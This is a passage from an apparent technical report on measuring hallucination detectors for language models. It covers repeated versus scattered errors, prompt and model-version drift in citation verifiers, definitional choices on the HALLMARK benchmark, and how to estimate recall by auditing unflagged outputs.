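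A detector's overall score depends on what share of a model's hallucinations are repeated errors. On trivia questions, a measure of disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.51 on repeated errors for both LLaDA and Dream, two of the models. On scattered errors, its AUROC was 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. Its overall AUROC was lower for LLaDA, at about 0.61 compared with about 0.77 for Dream, because 77% of LLaDA's hallucinations were repeated errors, compared with 30% of Dream's. If LLaDA had had the same share of repeated errors as Dream, the measure's overall AUROC for LLaDA would have been about 0.82.

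Part of that gap is circular, because agreement between answers both defined the two groups and produced the detector's score. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.08 to 0.29 in AUROC. The question alone doesn't determine whether an error repeats. Of 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors were scattered on 181, and the reverse happened on only 17.

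Detectors that read activations seem to transfer better. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on answers from the model it was trained on. But all their probes did worse on answers from larger models, so a detector may work less well after an operator upgrades the model that writes the answers. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

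### A different prompt or date

Rewording a detector's prompt can change its error rates, even when the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues tried this with four models, and FPR moved by 10 to 37 percentage points for three of them. GPT-5.1's FPR fell from 0.580 with the standard prompt to 0.212 with a shorter one, but its recall also fell, from 0.914 to 0.720. The models stayed in nearly the same order, so a benchmark is a better guide to which model to choose than to how many false alarms that model will raise with a different prompt.

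Claude Opus 4.7's results changed in a similar way between May and September 2026. Kim and colleagues used the same prompt, references and settings both times, and attribute the difference to changes in the hosted service behind the model's name. The last two columns assume 10,000 references, 200 of them hallucinated.

| | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.752 | 0.072 | 17.6% | 856 |
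| September | 0.906 | 0.154 | 10.7% | 1,690 |

The September version would catch 31 more hallucinated references but raise about 800 more false alarms. A conference that planned its reviewers' time around the May figures would have set aside only half the time it needed. Opus's precision was above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.3% in May but below it in September, although nobody reran Gemini then.

The material being checked also changes over time. Many language models treat a paper as suspicious if it appeared after their training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 10% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 but 59.5% of those from 2024 and 2025. Its recall also rose, but at a base rate of 2% its precision would still fall from 9.3% to 2.8%. Opus was almost unaffected in the May run, with false positive rates of 7.2% and 7.3%. When tested on 35 genuine preprints from February 2026, 15 of 18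 verifiers flagged them all. Authors cite recent work heavily, so a test on older papers can badly understate the false alarms a conference will get.

The results of tools that look things up in databases depend on whether the databases respond. In a small test of 119 references, Kim and colleagues found that a verifier cleared 24% of flags when one preprint database was responding, but only 12% when it wasn't. They note that citation benchmarks, including their own, don't yet report this.

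### A different definition

The top-ranked verifier on HALLMARK depends on whether a real paper cited with wrong details counts as a hallucination. Four of the benchmark's 14 hallucination types involve such errors, such as naming the wrong conference, and they make up 139 of the 519 hallucinated references in its second test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 systems under three definitions of hallucination, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when flags match labels perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

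| References to real papers with wrong details | Two-stage cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count as correct | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade flags 99% of these references and bibtex-updater flags 60%. If the references count as correct, those flags become false alarms, and the FPR rises from about 6% to 35% for the cascade and from 8% to 24% for bibtex-updater. This change moves bibtex-updater to first among the 20 systems. These rates depend on the benchmark's mix of errors, and a conference might receive far more or far fewer references with wrong details.

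Conferences don't agree on the definition either. Kim and colleagues report that ICML 2026 told its area chairs to count a reference as hallucinated only if they couldn't find any document with a similar title. ICLR 2026 also counted references that got a real paper's details egregiously wrong, and ACL 2026 listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them. An ICML organiser who chose the cascade for its score under the broad definition would choose the wrong one of the two systems. Benchmarks that publish results for each type of error let users recalculate the scores under their own definition.

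### Why checking only the flags misleads

An operator can measure error rates on live outputs instead of relying on a benchmark. The data usually come from reviewers' verdicts on flagged outputs, but these measure only precision. Suppose reviewers check Detector A's 590 flags and confirm 100 hallucinations. If those are the only hallucinations among the 10,000 answers, the base rate is 1% and recall is 100%. If A missed another 900, the base rate is 10% and recall is 10%. The reviewers' verdicts would be the same in both cases. The FPR is much less uncertain, at 4.9% in the first case and 5.4% in the second.

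If reviewers confirm fewer hallucinations this month than last, the model may be making fewer errors or the detector may be missing more of them. Retraining the detector on reviewed flags doesn't solve the problem, because the new training data contain none of the errors it missed.

To estimate recall and the base rate, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs the detector didn't flag. Suppose an operator samples 1,000 of the 9,410 answers A passed and finds 11 hallucinations. That implies about 104 misses in total, so recall is 100 ÷ 204, or 49%, and the base rate is about 2.0%. These estimates are rough because the sample contains so few errors. The 95% confidence interval for the number of misses is about 52 to 184, which puts recall between 35% and 66% and the base rate between 1.5% and 2.8%.

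If a random sample of n outputs contains no hallucinations, the true rate may still be above zero, with an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3 ÷ n. The table applies this bound to the 8,350 answers that Detector B passed, assuming that reviewers have confirmed its 180 catches.

| Unflagged answers checked, no errors found | Upper bound on error rate | Most misses | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
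| 100 | 3.0% | 246 | 42% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 83 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 96% |

When 2% of all answers are hallucinated, B could miss almost a third of the hallucinations and still meet a bound of 1%. B's true error rate among the answers it passes is 0.24%, so an audit of 300 of those answers would find no errors about half the time.

The operator can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely more common. The operator must then weight each miss by the number of answers it represents. If the operator checks one in two of the highest-scoring unflagged answers and one in 20 of the rest, each miss found in the first group counts as two and each miss found in the second counts as 20.

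Audits need much better labels than most benchmarks have. If the labelling system of Obeso and colleagues had the same error rates on the 1,000 answers in A's audit, it would mark about 165 as hallucinated, although only about 11 were. The operator would estimate A's recall at 6% instead of 50%. A person could recheck only those 165 answers instead of all 1,000. The labeller would have overlooked about a fifth of A's misses, so the operator would correct for this by dividing the number of confirmed hallucinations by 0.806. That correction may be too small, because hallucinations the detector missed may also be harder than average for the labeller to catch.

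An audit describes only the period it covers. To notice changes in the detector between audits, an operator can run it every month on a fixed set of labelled outputs. If the set included 500 correct outputs, a change like the one in Opus 4.7 would raise the number of false alarms from 36 to 77, too large a difference to attribute to chance. A fixed set can't reveal changes in the outputs themselves, so it doesn't replace random audits.

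### How uncertain the break-even ratio is

Uncertainty about error rates also makes the choice between detectors uncertain. A and B are equally good when a miss is 12.25 times as bad as a false alarm, but that ratio is exact only if their recall, FPR and the base rate are known exactly. Suppose A and B are two thresholds of one detector, and a tester estimated their error rates from 1,000 correct outputs and a limited number of hallucinated ones. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the break-even ratio.

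| Hallucinated outputs in the test | Base rate | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Known to be 2% | 9.5 to 16 |
| 50 | Known to be 2% | 8 to 18 |
| 200 | Estimated at 2% by auditing 1,000 unflagged answers | 8 to 18 |

A hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer B in every row. If it puts the ratio at 15, it can't be sure which detector is better. It could test more hallucinated outputs or audit more answers, but if the two detectors' errors do nearly the same total harm, choosing the wrong detector matters little.

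These ranges cover only sampling error, and changes over time can be larger. At a base rate of 2%, the May figures for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give a break-even ratio of about 4 (range zero to about 9). With the September figures for Opus, the ratio is about 12 (range about 8 to 17). A conference that considered a miss six times as bad as a false alarm would have chosen Opus in May, but that choice would have been wrong by September.
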